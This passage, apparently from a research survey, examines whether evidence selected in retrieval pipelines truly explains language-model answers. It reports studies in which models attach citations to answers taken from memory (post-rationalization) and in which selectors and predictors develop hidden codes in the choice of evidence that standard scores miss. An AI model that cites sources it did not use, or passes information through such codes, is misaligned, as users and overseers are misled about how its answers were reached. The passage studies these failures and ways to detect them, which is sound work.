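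The extra penalty was important. When Xu and colleagues added the edited documents without it, the bypass rate fell to 27.2 percent, but counterfactual accuracy was 38.5 percent, slightly worse than with standard distillation. The student was less likely to repeat the old answer but no better at finding the new one, so a low bypass rate alone does not show that a model uses its evidence well.

The best results came from showing the teacher, but not the student, the exact passage that determined the answer. This improved all four measures over the untrained student, including original accuracy, which rose by more than 11 points. This method requires someone to mark the right passage for every training question, which many pipelines try to avoid. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to pay more attention to evidence without losing accuracy.

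### Rewards for agreeing with the evidence

Another approach is to reward a model when its stated reasoning agrees with the evidence. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, did this for heart diagnoses from hospital records and for questions from the American bar exam. A program scored each attempt on its format, on whether the answer was correct, and on *grounding*, which counted double. A separate language model measured grounding by comparing the written reasoning to each piece of evidence and estimating how likely the evidence was to support it and how likely to contradict it. The reward used the difference between these two estimates for the piece of evidence with the most decisive result.

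Before training, 31.8 percent of the diagnostic predictions from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters were both correct and well supported by the patient's record, and afterwards 61.6 percent were. Predictions that were wrong and contradicted by the record fell from 11.6 to 2.4 percent. On the bar exam, the share of an 8-billion-parameter model's correct answers that had support roughly doubled, from 32.8 to 67.6 percent, but its accuracy barely changed and the test had only 173 questions.

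Tamo and colleagues call this last measure *faithfulness*. It measures whether the evidence supports what the model wrote, which is neither of the two kinds of faithfulness that matter for the argument about selections. A model that remembers the Vistula can write "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and Warsaw stands on the Vistula" and get the full reward whether or not the passage influenced its answer. The reward does discourage some bypasses. If the passage put her birthplace in Paris, the same sentence would contradict the evidence and lose points. But it does so only when the evidence and the model's memory disagree, and Tamo and colleagues did not build their training data to include such examples.

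The grounding reward also made diagnoses less accurate. A Llama model trained on correctness and format alone scored 57.5 for diagnostic accuracy, against 54.5 with the grounding reward. Two Gemma models lost about 3 and 5 points. In a field like medicine, a developer may accept that loss, because reasoning that a doctor can check against the record is useful even when it isn't how the model reached its diagnosis. The grounding measure is an estimate by another model, and when Tamo and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different one, the gains were smaller.

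### Models with little to remember

The most direct remedy is to give the answering model less knowledge of its own. To do this, Cohen and colleagues replaced most names in the training text with placeholders. Their program does the same to the question and the passage before passing them to the model, then restores the names in the output. A passage about Curie might become "PERSON1's birthplace was PLACE1" and "PLACE1 stands on the river PLACE2". The model can still combine the two facts, but it cannot recall anything about PERSON1 from training.

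Training on placeholders nearly eliminates a model's ability to answer questions without a passage. With no passage, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on ordinary text answered 33.4 percent of the questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, while its counterpart trained on placeholders answered 1.8 percent. None of the models trained on placeholders got above 4 percent.

The loss of memory didn't hurt performance when evidence was available. When Cohen and colleagues searched Wikipedia and gave the results to the models, the placeholder version answered 63.4 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly and the ordinary version 52.8 percent. The placeholder version also declined to answer more often, 17 percent of the time compared with 10 percent. These comparisons are with ordinary models of the same size and training, which recall far less than the large models developers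 would use.

Replacing names with placeholders doesn't remove everything the model could recognize. The program missed between 10 and 13 percent of the names, and it left numbers and dates alone so that the text would still make sense. Descriptions can also identify someone. Very few people fit "PERSON1 won two Nobel Prizes", so a selection that included fact 3 could still point to Marie Curie. These models also keep their general knowledge and did better than ordinary ones on tests of common sense, so they can still guess a plausible answer when the evidence lacks one.

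A developer could replace the names in an ordinary large model's input with placeholders, without retraining the model. This would remove the model's easiest way of recalling what it already knows, though it could sometimes work out the missing names from the rest of the text. It would also make some questions harder, because a name often carries useful information, such as whether PLACE1 is a city or a country.

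### When memory makes answers better

Yeh and Li treat Gemma's refusals as a fault. They argue that if a search returns an irrelevant document and the model knows the answer, the model should point out that the evidence is missing and still answer. By that standard, the base version of Gemma did far better than the instruction-tuned one.

Memory can also correct a bad selection. Suppose the question is which river runs through Marie Curie's birthplace, and the selector passes on only an old schoolbook's claim that she was born in Paris. A model that follows this evidence will wrongly answer "the Seine", while one that answers "the Vistula" from memory will be right. Xu and colleagues make the same point about their own tests. They warn against treating a model's following of an edited document as a general sign of trustworthiness, since a real document can be false or written to deceive.

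How much the selected evidence helps depends on whether the model or the document is more likely to be right. The document is usually more reliable for recent events, a company's internal records, or a medical guideline that has changed since the model's training. The model may be more reliable when the fact is well known and the search results are poor.

Letting the answering model use its memory can make answers more accurate, but the selected evidence may no longer explain the answer. If the model rejects a mistaken source and answers correctly from memory, the user can at least see that the evidence doesn't match the answer. If its memory agrees with the evidence, the user can't tell whether the evidence affected the answer. A model can even answer first and add a suitable citation afterwards. A pipeline that allows the use of memory would need to mark the answers that relied on it, for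 instance by running the answering stage again without the evidence and telling the user when the answer stays the same. This test would also flag answers that the model took from the text but could have given without it.

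## What the choice of evidence reveals beyond its words

Premise 4 requires that the selected evidence inform the answering stage only through what its words say. But the choice of evidence can also carry information. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of a patient who has either bacterial pneumonia or a common cold. A selector reads the whole medical record. If pneumonia is likely, it shows the patient's height, and otherwise it shows the patient's hair colour. Neither detail has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can diagnose the patient as accurately as someone with the full record.

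*Encoding* occurs when the choice of evidence reveals more about the answer than the words of the evidence do. It doesn't violate the conditional-independence equation, because the reader sees only the selection from the record.

### A definition, and three coins

Let *v* be the part of the input that the selector shows, *a* the values in that part, and *y* the label. The explanation encodes if, for selections that actually occur,

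P(y | values of v are a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | values of v are a)

For a patient 170 centimetres tall, the right-hand side is the share of all patients of that height who have pneumonia. The left-hand side is much higher, because the selector shows height only when pneumonia is likely.

Puli and colleagues prove that encoding occurs only if it is uncertain from the values shown whether the selector would have chosen them, and knowing that it chose them changes the probability of the label. A selector that always shows the same part of the input therefore can't encode, and neither can one that chooses at random.

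Their smallest example uses three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0 or 1. If *c* is 1, the label copies *a* with probability 0.9. If *c* is 0, it copies *b* with probability 0.9. The selector shows only *a* when *c* is 1 and only *b* when *c* is 0, so it never shows *c*.

Suppose it shows that *a* is 1. A reader who knows the selection rule can infer that *c* is 1, so the label is 1 with probability 0.9. A reader who knows only the value of *a* has to average over both possibilities for *c*:

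P(y = 1 | a = 1) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7

When *c* is 0, the label follows *b*, which is unrelated to *a*, so *a* matches the label with probability 0.5. Over many throws, a reader who knows the rule is right 90 percent of the time, while someone who always learns *a* is right 70 percent of the time. The difference comes from the hidden coin, *c*. If the selector also showed *c*, the values alone would be enough for 90 percent accuracy.

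### Three kinds of encoding

Puli and colleagues distinguish three kinds. The pneumonia example is *position-based*, since all the information lies in which item the selector shows.

In *prediction-based* encoding, the selector predicts the label and then shows the text that makes that label look most likely. One example is the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The selector uses "not great" to predict that the review is negative, then shows "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a bad review but describes the reviewer's day.

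The coins are an example of *marginal* encoding, in which the selector shows the item that determines the label and leaves out the one that determines which item matters. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means that a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level means that a chest X-ray may be a better one. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out the troponin level, which is the reason for looking at the scan.

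Only position-based encoding requires the reader to know the code. In the other two examples, someone who considers only what the selected evidence says will usually reach the right label. With the coins, a reader who guesses that the label matches the coin shown is right 90 percent of the time, though the coin's value alone justifies only 70 percent confidence.

A selection can therefore encode while premise 4 holds. The selector in the earlier example compared two conflicting search results and passed on only the sentence about the Vistula. Its choice depended on text it left out, so the choice encoded, but the answering stage only copied the river's name from the sentence. Premise 4 fails when the answering stage uses the choice itself.

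### Why common scores miss it

Researchers often score explanations by how well they predict the label, and encoding can inflate these scores. ROAR removes the selected evidence from the input and trains a new model on the rest. The worse that model does, the higher the explanation's score. In the coin example, the selector that shows *a* leaves *b* and *c*. When *c* is 1, *b* doesn't affect the label, and *c* alone doesn't favour either label. The new model can only guess, so the explanation gets a perfect score even though it hides *c*.

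Puli and colleagues use the name FRESH for a similar score that deletes the selected items instead of masking them, and it fails in the same way. The FRESH pipeline of Jain and colleagues instead trains its classifier on the selected words, and Jethani and colleagues likewise describe ROAR as training a new model on the selected part. This version fails for a different reason, because the new model can learn the code. Trained on enough patients, it would learn that height means pneumonia.

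Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to prevent that. They train one model to predict the label from random parts of the input, so the choice of parts carries no information during training. They then measure how well this model predicts the label from the parts that the explanation selects. In the version that Puli and colleagues analyse, the score is the average log probability that the model gives to the correct label. Certainty in the correct label scores 0, and an even guess between two labels scores −0.69.

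The next table applies EVAL-X to the coins. It also applies STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose instead.

| What the selector shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* and the coin that the label follows | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that the label follows | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always *a* | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always *c* | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

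EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first, and Puli and colleagues prove that an encoding explanation can never get the best possible score. But designers usually limit the length of explanations, and among selectors that may show only one coin, the one that encodes gets the highest EVAL-X score. Accuracy is a worse measure than log probability, because it gives the encoding selector 90 percent, the same as the complete explanation.

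STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information that the choice adds about the label)

The second term is the mutual information between the label and whether the selector chose this part, given the values. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. For the coins it is about 0.10, and Puli and colleagues set α to 20, so the penalty is about 2. With two equally likely labels, an explanation that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69, so any lower score is a sign of encoding. In practice, trained models estimate both terms, and a large α magnifies any error in the second.

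### A test on a language model's explanations

Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X on explanations from Llama 3, a 2024 language model. They generated 10,000 short reviews from a template. Each review gave one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the movie, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending has the same role as coin *c*, because it determines which adjective counts.

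The model was instructed to give the review's sentiment and an explanation made of words from the review. The explanation had to use as few words as possible but include all the words the model had looked at. If the model had included all those words, the explanation would have contained the ending and would not have encoded the sentiment in the choice of words.

One review called the day "resplendent" and the movie "hollow". When the review ended normally, Llama 3 selected only "hollow" as evidence. When the ending reversed the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". On more than 70 percent of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the movie and left out the ending.

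To compute the score, they kept the reviews with the five most common selections, 8,136 in all, and fine-tuned two small language models to estimate the two terms. EVAL-X came to −0.497 and the information term to 0.114, which gives

−0.497 − 20 × 0.114 = −2.78

This is far below −0.69. The count of missing endings is probably better evidence than the score, since it doesn't rely on estimates. The test covers one model and artificial reviews, and the two instructions conflict, so a different prompt might have produced the missing words. The test does show that asking a model to list everything it used isn't enough to get a complete list.

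The test had no second model answering from these selections, so it doesn't show a code passing between two stages. A second model given only "hollow" would call the review negative because of what the word means, though the user would still be misled about why the system chose that adjective.

### Codes that develop in training

Position codes do develop when a selector and a predictor train together. Jethani and colleagues tested several systems on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. In one of them, L2X, the selector passed on a single pixel, and the predictor still named the right digit 96.0 percent of the time. Given the same pixels, the EVAL-X model was right 11.4 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. L2X's selector had recognised the digit and picked a pixel whose position stood for it, and its predictor had learned what each position meant. Another system signalled some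 digits by selecting very few pixels or none.

Training can produce these codes without anyone designing them, because it rewards accuracy and discourages long selections, and a code gives high accuracy with the shortest possible selection. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as labels, the best solution to this kind of training never selects more than one feature.

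Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor separately, on random selections, so that it can't learn a code. Its digit selections scored 86.7 percent under EVAL-X. Two radiologists also compared the regions that four systems selected on chest X-rays, and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best. The other three averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

Marginal encoding doesn't need a cooperative predictor, so separate training doesn't prevent it. Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X on composite images in which a patch of colour determined which of two animal photos set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it chose the photo that set the label and left out the colour on every image.

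Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, reached a similar verdict with a different test. They separate two problems. A selector has *label leakage* if knowing that it made this selection changes the probability of the label. It has *feature leakage* if knowing this changes the probability of the values it left out. In one of their examples, the label is the sum of two coins. The selector shows the first coin if both are 1, the second if exactly one of them is 1, and nothing if both are 0:

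| Coins | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | First coin, 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | Second coin, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | Second coin, 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | Nothing | 0 |

A reader who knows the rule can recover the label and both coins every time, from less than one coin on average.

For a problem with ten binary features, Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy possible without leakage at each selection length. L2X, REAL-X and two other existing systems beat that limit, which is possible only with leakage. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) still lists REAL-X as a method that avoids leakage, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Its own method keeps joint training but fills the gaps with random values drawn from the data instead of zeros. This makes it hard for the predictor to distinguish real values from random ones, and so to read a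 code from the pattern of gaps. The experiments found no leakage, though the method rules it out completely only if the random values fit the selected ones perfectly.

### What leakage means for a document

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values in that selection. Such a selector would make the same choice just as often if the rest of the input changed.

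Almost no selector for question answering could meet this condition. Suppose it selects facts 1 and 4 of the Curie passage, and someone changes fact 5 to "Marie Curie's birthplace stands on the river Vistula." A good selector would now select fact 5 alone. Its choice depends even on the sentences it leaves out, because it has to compare sentences to pick the best.

Oosterhuis and colleagues built a selector that does meet the condition. It uncovers the input one piece at a time, bases each decision only on the pieces it has uncovered, and never drops one. It therefore has to make its first pick without seeing any of the input. The equivalent for documents would be a search system that opens pages one at a time and passes on every page it has opened, including the useless ones. Such a system would also meet the condition, but it would lose much of the brevity that makes a selection useful.

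Leakage in this strict sense is normal in question answering and often harmless. The more serious risk for premise 4 is that the choice of evidence acts as a code that the answering stage can read.

### Could language-model pipelines develop a code?

The choice of sentences could in principle signal the answer through a code, regardless of what the sentences say. There are 4,950 ways to pick two sentences from a document of 100, so each pair could stand for a different answer, and a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers. But the answering stage can use such a code only if it has some way to learn it.

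Neither selection-inference system trains its stages to agree on a code. The first uses a frozen model, and the second trains its models separately on reference proofs, so any code between the stages would be accidental.

FRESH only partly prevents the choice of evidence from revealing the label. Its extractor is fixed before the classifier trains, so it can't adapt to the classifier, but the classifier can still learn patterns in what the extractor selects. If the extractor happened to pick actors' names more often from negative reviews, the classifier could learn to associate names with the negative label. Jethani and colleagues raise the same objection to ROAR, and it applies to any pipeline whose developer fine-tunes the answering stage on the selector's output.

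Training by reward also gives the selector an incentive to signal the answer through its choice of evidence. EviOmni's rewards favour short evidence that leads to the right answer, and its extractor and generator are the same model during training. These conditions are close to those under which L2X learned to encode digits in the positions of the pixels it selected. An extractor that writes its own text could encode the answer in its wording as well as in its choice of facts.

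There are reasons to doubt that the evidence came to depend on a private code. Zhao and colleagues use the answer from evidence alone only to compute the reward. Training adjusts the probability of the rationale, the evidence and an answer written with all the passages in view, so the model gets no direct practice at reading its own evidence. In the final tests, a separately fine-tuned generator did nearly as well with the evidence as with the full passages, which would be surprising if the evidence relied on such a code. It would also be much easier for the extractor to write the answer in plain words.

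A code in EviOmni is therefore possible, but nobody has demonstrated one. A developer could check by paraphrasing the evidence or giving it to a model from a different family. If accuracy dropped sharply while the meaning stayed the same, the answers must have depended on something other than the meaning.

A capable model might also draw conclusions from the selector's choice without being trained to. Suppose the question is whether a contract allows early termination, and the selector finds nothing to pass on. The answering stage may well conclude that the answer is no. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests entirely on the selector's choice, since no text was passed on.

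### Training against a misleading selector

One possible defence is to train the answering stage with a second selector that tries to fool it. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea from interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover it can't fully trust. The verifier, Arthur, is a language model that answers a question from a text. A helpful selector, Merlin, masks part of the text to make the right answer as likely as possible, while an adversary, Morgana, masks part of it to make a wrong answer likely. Arthur isn't told which of them prepared the text, and it learns to answer correctly or decline.

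Deiseroth and colleagues designed their training to reduce unsupported answers. On misleading text, models with 1 to 4 billion parameters gave wrong answers 25 to 60 percentage points less often after the training. The method should also discourage codes. If Arthur learned that height means pneumonia, Morgana could show the height of a patient with a cold, and Arthur would learn not to trust the code.

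The formal result behind this is that if Arthur answers correctly with Merlin's text at least 90 percent of the time, and Morgana fools it at most 10 percent of the time, then for two equally likely answers the selected features carry at least 0.28 bits of information about the answer, out of a possible 1. The bound applies to the information that the presence of those features in an input gives about the answer, so a code based only on which features are chosen wouldn't count towards it. The guarantee is also modest, and it assumes that both selectors search well, whereas the ones in these experiments use a shortcut that masks one word or sentence at a time. Deiseroth and colleagues did not test for codes directly.

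### What a selection reveals about the question

In a selection-inference system, the selector receives the question and uses it to choose statements, but the inference model does not receive it. The choice of statements therefore gives the inference model some information about the question, much as feature leakage reveals something about the values left out.

The five facts in the Curie passage can form ten pairs. If the selector passes on facts 1 and 4, the question is very likely about the river at Marie Curie's birthplace. If it passes on facts 1 and 3, the question is more likely to be about her life. If a model has learned from the worked examples in its prompt that the statements belong together, it can use the choice of pair to decide which conclusion to write.

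No selector can choose evidence to suit the question without some of this leak. Its effect on the answers is unknown. The experiments in which Creswell and Shanahan swapped or removed the evidence don't isolate it. A more direct test would give the inference model the same pairs of statements under two prompts, with one describing the statements as chosen to answer a question and the other describing them as drawn at random. If the model wrote different conclusions, it would be relying on the choice as well as the words.

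## Evidence chosen to fit an answer already reached

*Post-rationalization* means settling on an answer first and then finding text to support it. A pipeline's structure doesn't prevent a selector from doing this. If a selector did, information-flow faithfulness would hold but premise 5 would fail, as with the selector that chose between two conflicting search results.

On the Curie passage, one selector might read facts 1 and 4 and notice that together they answer the question. Another might recall the Vistula from training and then look for sentences that link Curie to that river. Both pass on facts 1 and 4, so nobody can tell from the selection which one made it. But if a later sentence cast doubt on the Warsaw birthplace, the selector that worked from the passage would probably include it, while the one that started from the Vistula could easily leave it out.

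Small selectors could also solve the task before selecting evidence, as FRESH's support model does when it learns to label whole reviews. But that model had to get the label from the review, whereas a large selector may have the answer before it reads the source and can work through several steps while reading.

Some researchers explicitly instruct the model to choose evidence that fits an answer it has already reached. Zhao and colleagues, for example, prompt their extractor to "reason how the passages lead to the answer" before it writes any evidence.

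### Correct citations and faithful citations

The closest measurements come from systems that cite sources in their answers. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model writes that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that contains this fact. If the model took the answer from the document, the citation is faithful. If it remembered the answer and then looked for a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the output is identical.

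Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, estimated how often models attach citations to answers that come from memory. They changed a number or date throughout the retrieved passages and counted an answer that kept the original value as remembered. Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, this happened in 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the cases they could classify. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of these remembered claims still carried a citation, about the same share as claims taken from the passages. A citation therefore doesn't show readers whether the model used the source.

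Within one model family, the rate rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 13.3 percent for the largest. That fits the idea that larger models remember more answers and then look for evidence to support them, although the highest rate came from an 8-billion-parameter model in another family.

Abbas and colleagues also found that an automatic check of whether the passages supported a claim couldn't distinguish remembered claims from the others. The checker must be partly at fault, since the edited passages no longer contained the remembered value. In ordinary use, though, the passage usually agrees with the model's memory, and then even a perfect checker would approve the citation.

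### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised a test for post-rationalization that works like this:

1. A model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement and append them to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the altered passage for that statement.

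The passage that really supports the statement usually stays in the input, so a model that cites what it used should keep citing that passage. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to write cited answers. It cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when they planted the words in a random document, and 57 percent of the time when they planted them in a document that the model had judged relevant but not cited.

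They describe this result as up to 57 percent of citations being post-rationalized. The figure is how often one kind of planted passage was cited in runs where the original statement reappeared. It doesn't measure how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They always planted the statement's longest four-word sequence, measured in characters. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

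They also added a control. Editing the input might change the citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words removed)

For a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, they could work out the second term, the control, without running anything. Removing the four words restores the original input, and because the model always writes its most likely next token, it gives the original answer again. That answer didn't cite the passage, so the control is zero.

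The control is important for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited these passages 79 to 90 percent of the time with the planted words and 100 percent of the time without them, because they were chosen for having been cited. The high rate after planting is therefore not by itself evidence of post-rationalization.

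The next table gives the attributable rates for uncited passages. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards based mainly on correct final answers.

| Questions | Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
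| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training on answer rewards didn't help. The only statistically significant change was that R-Search got worse on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so the tests could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents had also been trained to search, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Still, the result is to be expected from a reward that doesn't depend on which passage the model cites. EviOmni's extractor also learned from answer rewards, so there is little reason to expect that its training prevented post-rationalization.

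Khan and Bhuyan point out that a model that moves its citation could be following its instructions, since the prompt told it to answer only from the passages and the altered passage does contain the planted words. A moved citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model could have learned about Ledger from the right article and then placed the citation by matching words. The test mainly shows how loosely the citation is tied to whatever produced the answer.

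Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a relevant document and then with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of its internal state between the two runs. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. They suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering, though they studied only one model, mostly on simple factual questions.

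### From one call to two

Both planting studies tested systems that write the answer and its citations in a single call, with every passage in view. A two-call pipeline selects the evidence before the answering stage starts, so that stage can't attach it afterwards. The rates of 57 and 14 percent therefore don't estimate how often a pipeline's selection is a rationalization. The selector can still choose evidence to fit an answer it has already reached, because it has the question and the whole source.

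Choosing evidence to fit an answer can do more harm in a pipeline than in a single call, where a misplaced citation leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose fact 3 of the Curie passage ended with the stray words "on the river Vistula". A selector that had recalled the Vistula and was matching words might pass on fact 3 alone. The answering stage would probably answer "the Vistula", since the selection mentions no other river. The answer would then actually be based on the selected sentence, even though that sentence gives no good reason for it.

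### When a belief comes first

Initial beliefs seem to shape the reasoning that models write. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured the probability that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave each answer choice before reasoning, and treated a lopsided distribution as a strong belief. The models then wrote out their reasoning, and four other models judged which answer it supported.

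In the main analysis, which tested one model on common-sense questions, the model's reasoning was shorter when its belief was stronger, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other choices, and more often supported its original answer. This is only a correlation, and short reasoning is natural when a question is easy. The result of a further experiment is harder to dismiss. A model received reasoning that another model had written for an answer the first model did not already favor. On the same set of questions, it accepted that answer about half the time when its own belief was strong, and 78 to 83 percent of the time when its belief was weak.

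Beliefs can also affect which evidence a model finds. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that memory would be of little use. They had agents search these collections, sometimes after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The models reacted in very different ways:

- With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of runs in which the search returned any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 43.5. GPT-5.6 Sol was similar.
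- Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found such documents as often as before, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 22 points.
- Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 barely changed on either measure.

A wrong belief can therefore distort the search, the use of its results, or neither. How firmly someone states the belief matters too. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), four open models received a hint naming a wrong answer and text on the subject that didn't contain the right answer. When they committed to an answer, they gave the hinted one 58.6 percent of the time after a hedged hint and 81.8 percent after a confident one.

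None of these experiments tests a selector that picks sentences for a second model. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared what a large-model selector picks from the same document with and without an answer, or to have told the selector to support a wrong answer from the document. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) came close. It had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro quote evidence before answering in one condition and after answering in another, but compared only the accuracy of the answers. GPT-4 was about 4 to 5 points more accurate on four of five datasets when it answered first, and Gemini showed no significant difference. If the models had needed the quotations to work out their answers, quoting first should have helped.

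### Justifying an answer and explaining it

A mathematician may also be sure of a theorem for years before proving it, and the proof is no less valid. In the same way, facts 1 and 4 establish that Curie's birthplace is on the Vistula, regardless of how the selector chose them.

This objection is right about *justification*, which gives a reader grounds for accepting an answer. An *explanation* shows how the system reached the answer, and selected evidence can justify an answer without explaining it. Elbakian and Carton argue that justification is often enough, because a person can check whether a quotation supports the answer even if the model didn't use it. The usefulness of this check depends on whether bad evidence is a reliable sign of a wrong answer, which varied in their tests. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, GPT-4's quotations scored 76 out of 100 for overlap with evidence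 marked by people when its answer was right, and 11 when it was wrong. On HealthFC, a set of health questions, the scores were 37 and 29, so poor evidence was a weak sign of a wrong answer.

The comparison with proofs also fails for most documents. A valid proof stays valid whatever statements are added to it, but a further sentence can overturn a conclusion drawn from ordinary evidence, as with the schoolbook's claim about Paris. A selector that looks only for support is more likely to omit that sentence. This doesn't matter for a logic puzzle with consistent facts and rules, where a proof found after a guess is as good as any other. But when search results disagree, the reader needs to know whether the selector was looking for an answer or for support for one already chosen.

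### Testing a selector with a different answer

A developer can give the selector a different answer, ask for the best evidence for it, and check whether that evidence is as convincing as the original selection. People or a different model should judge the two selections without knowing which instruction produced which.

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, ran a version of this with small selectors based on BERT. They assigned each selector one of the answers to a multiple-choice reading question, right or wrong, and had it choose the most convincing sentence from the passage. People then answered the question from that sentence alone. On RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese students, the results for one of the best selectors were:

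| Answer the selector had to support | People chose it with no sentence | People chose it with the selector's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 52.5% | 74.6% |
| A wrong answer | 15.8% | 31.1% |

The selector nearly doubled the number of people who chose a wrong answer, but it was much more persuasive when the answer was right. Sentences that people picked for the same purpose did about as well, with 75.1 and 30.4 percent. The no-sentence column is needed because people could often guess the right answer from the question alone.

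A large model that can write its own evidence has more freedom to mislead. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), models wrote evidence for and against a conclusion. This evidence swayed models asked to judge only whether the conclusion followed logically from a premise, even though the prompt warned that the evidence might be made up.

On the original Curie passage, the best case for the Seine is facts 2 and 5, which a careful judge would reject because they concern the wrong Curie. With the two conflicting search results, the case for the Seine is as good as the case for the Vistula, so the selected evidence can't have settled the question by itself, and something else must have determined the selector's choice. A selector that picked an answer first and then found the only possible support would still pass this test, because the test measures how much freedom the source leaves the selector,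 not the order in which the selector worked.

A developer could test whether beliefs affect the selection by running the selector on the same document with no hint, a correct hint and a wrong hint, then comparing the results. A user's hint may affect the selector differently from the model's own belief, so a second test should start from the answer the model gives without the document. The developer would insert a sentence that contradicts this answer and count how often the selector leaves it out. As a control, they would repeat this with questions on which the model has no clear opinion. If the selector omitted contrary sentences mainly where the model's belief was strong, that would be good evidence of post-rationalization.

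Asking for evidence on both sides might reduce the problem. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models guess a hidden rule about number triples by proposing triples to test. The models often proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Prompts that made them consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate of the six reasoning models from 42 to 56 percent. But Xiao and Yu found that similar instructions could lead search agents to open more contrary documents and still answer less accurately. In a pipeline, a selector that passed along evidence for both sides would at least leave the choice between them to the answering stage, and a reader could see the evidence the system had rejected.

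## Tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The most common tests of selected evidence delete text and measure how the answer changes. If a selection contains what a model needed, the model should give the same answer from the selection alone and become less confident in that answer when the selection is removed. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned these two expectations into scores. Its benchmark has seven datasets, including film reviews and reading-comprehension questions, in which people have marked the evidence for each answer.

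### The two scores

A model first answers from the full text. The scores then track the probability, p, that it gives to *that* answer, right or wrong, when it gets only part of the text:

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(selection only)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the selection)

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it gets only the selected text, so a good selection has a low score. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected text is removed, so a good selection has a high score. Either score can be negative. Negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident with the selection than with the full text, which can happen when the rest of the text is distracting. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores.

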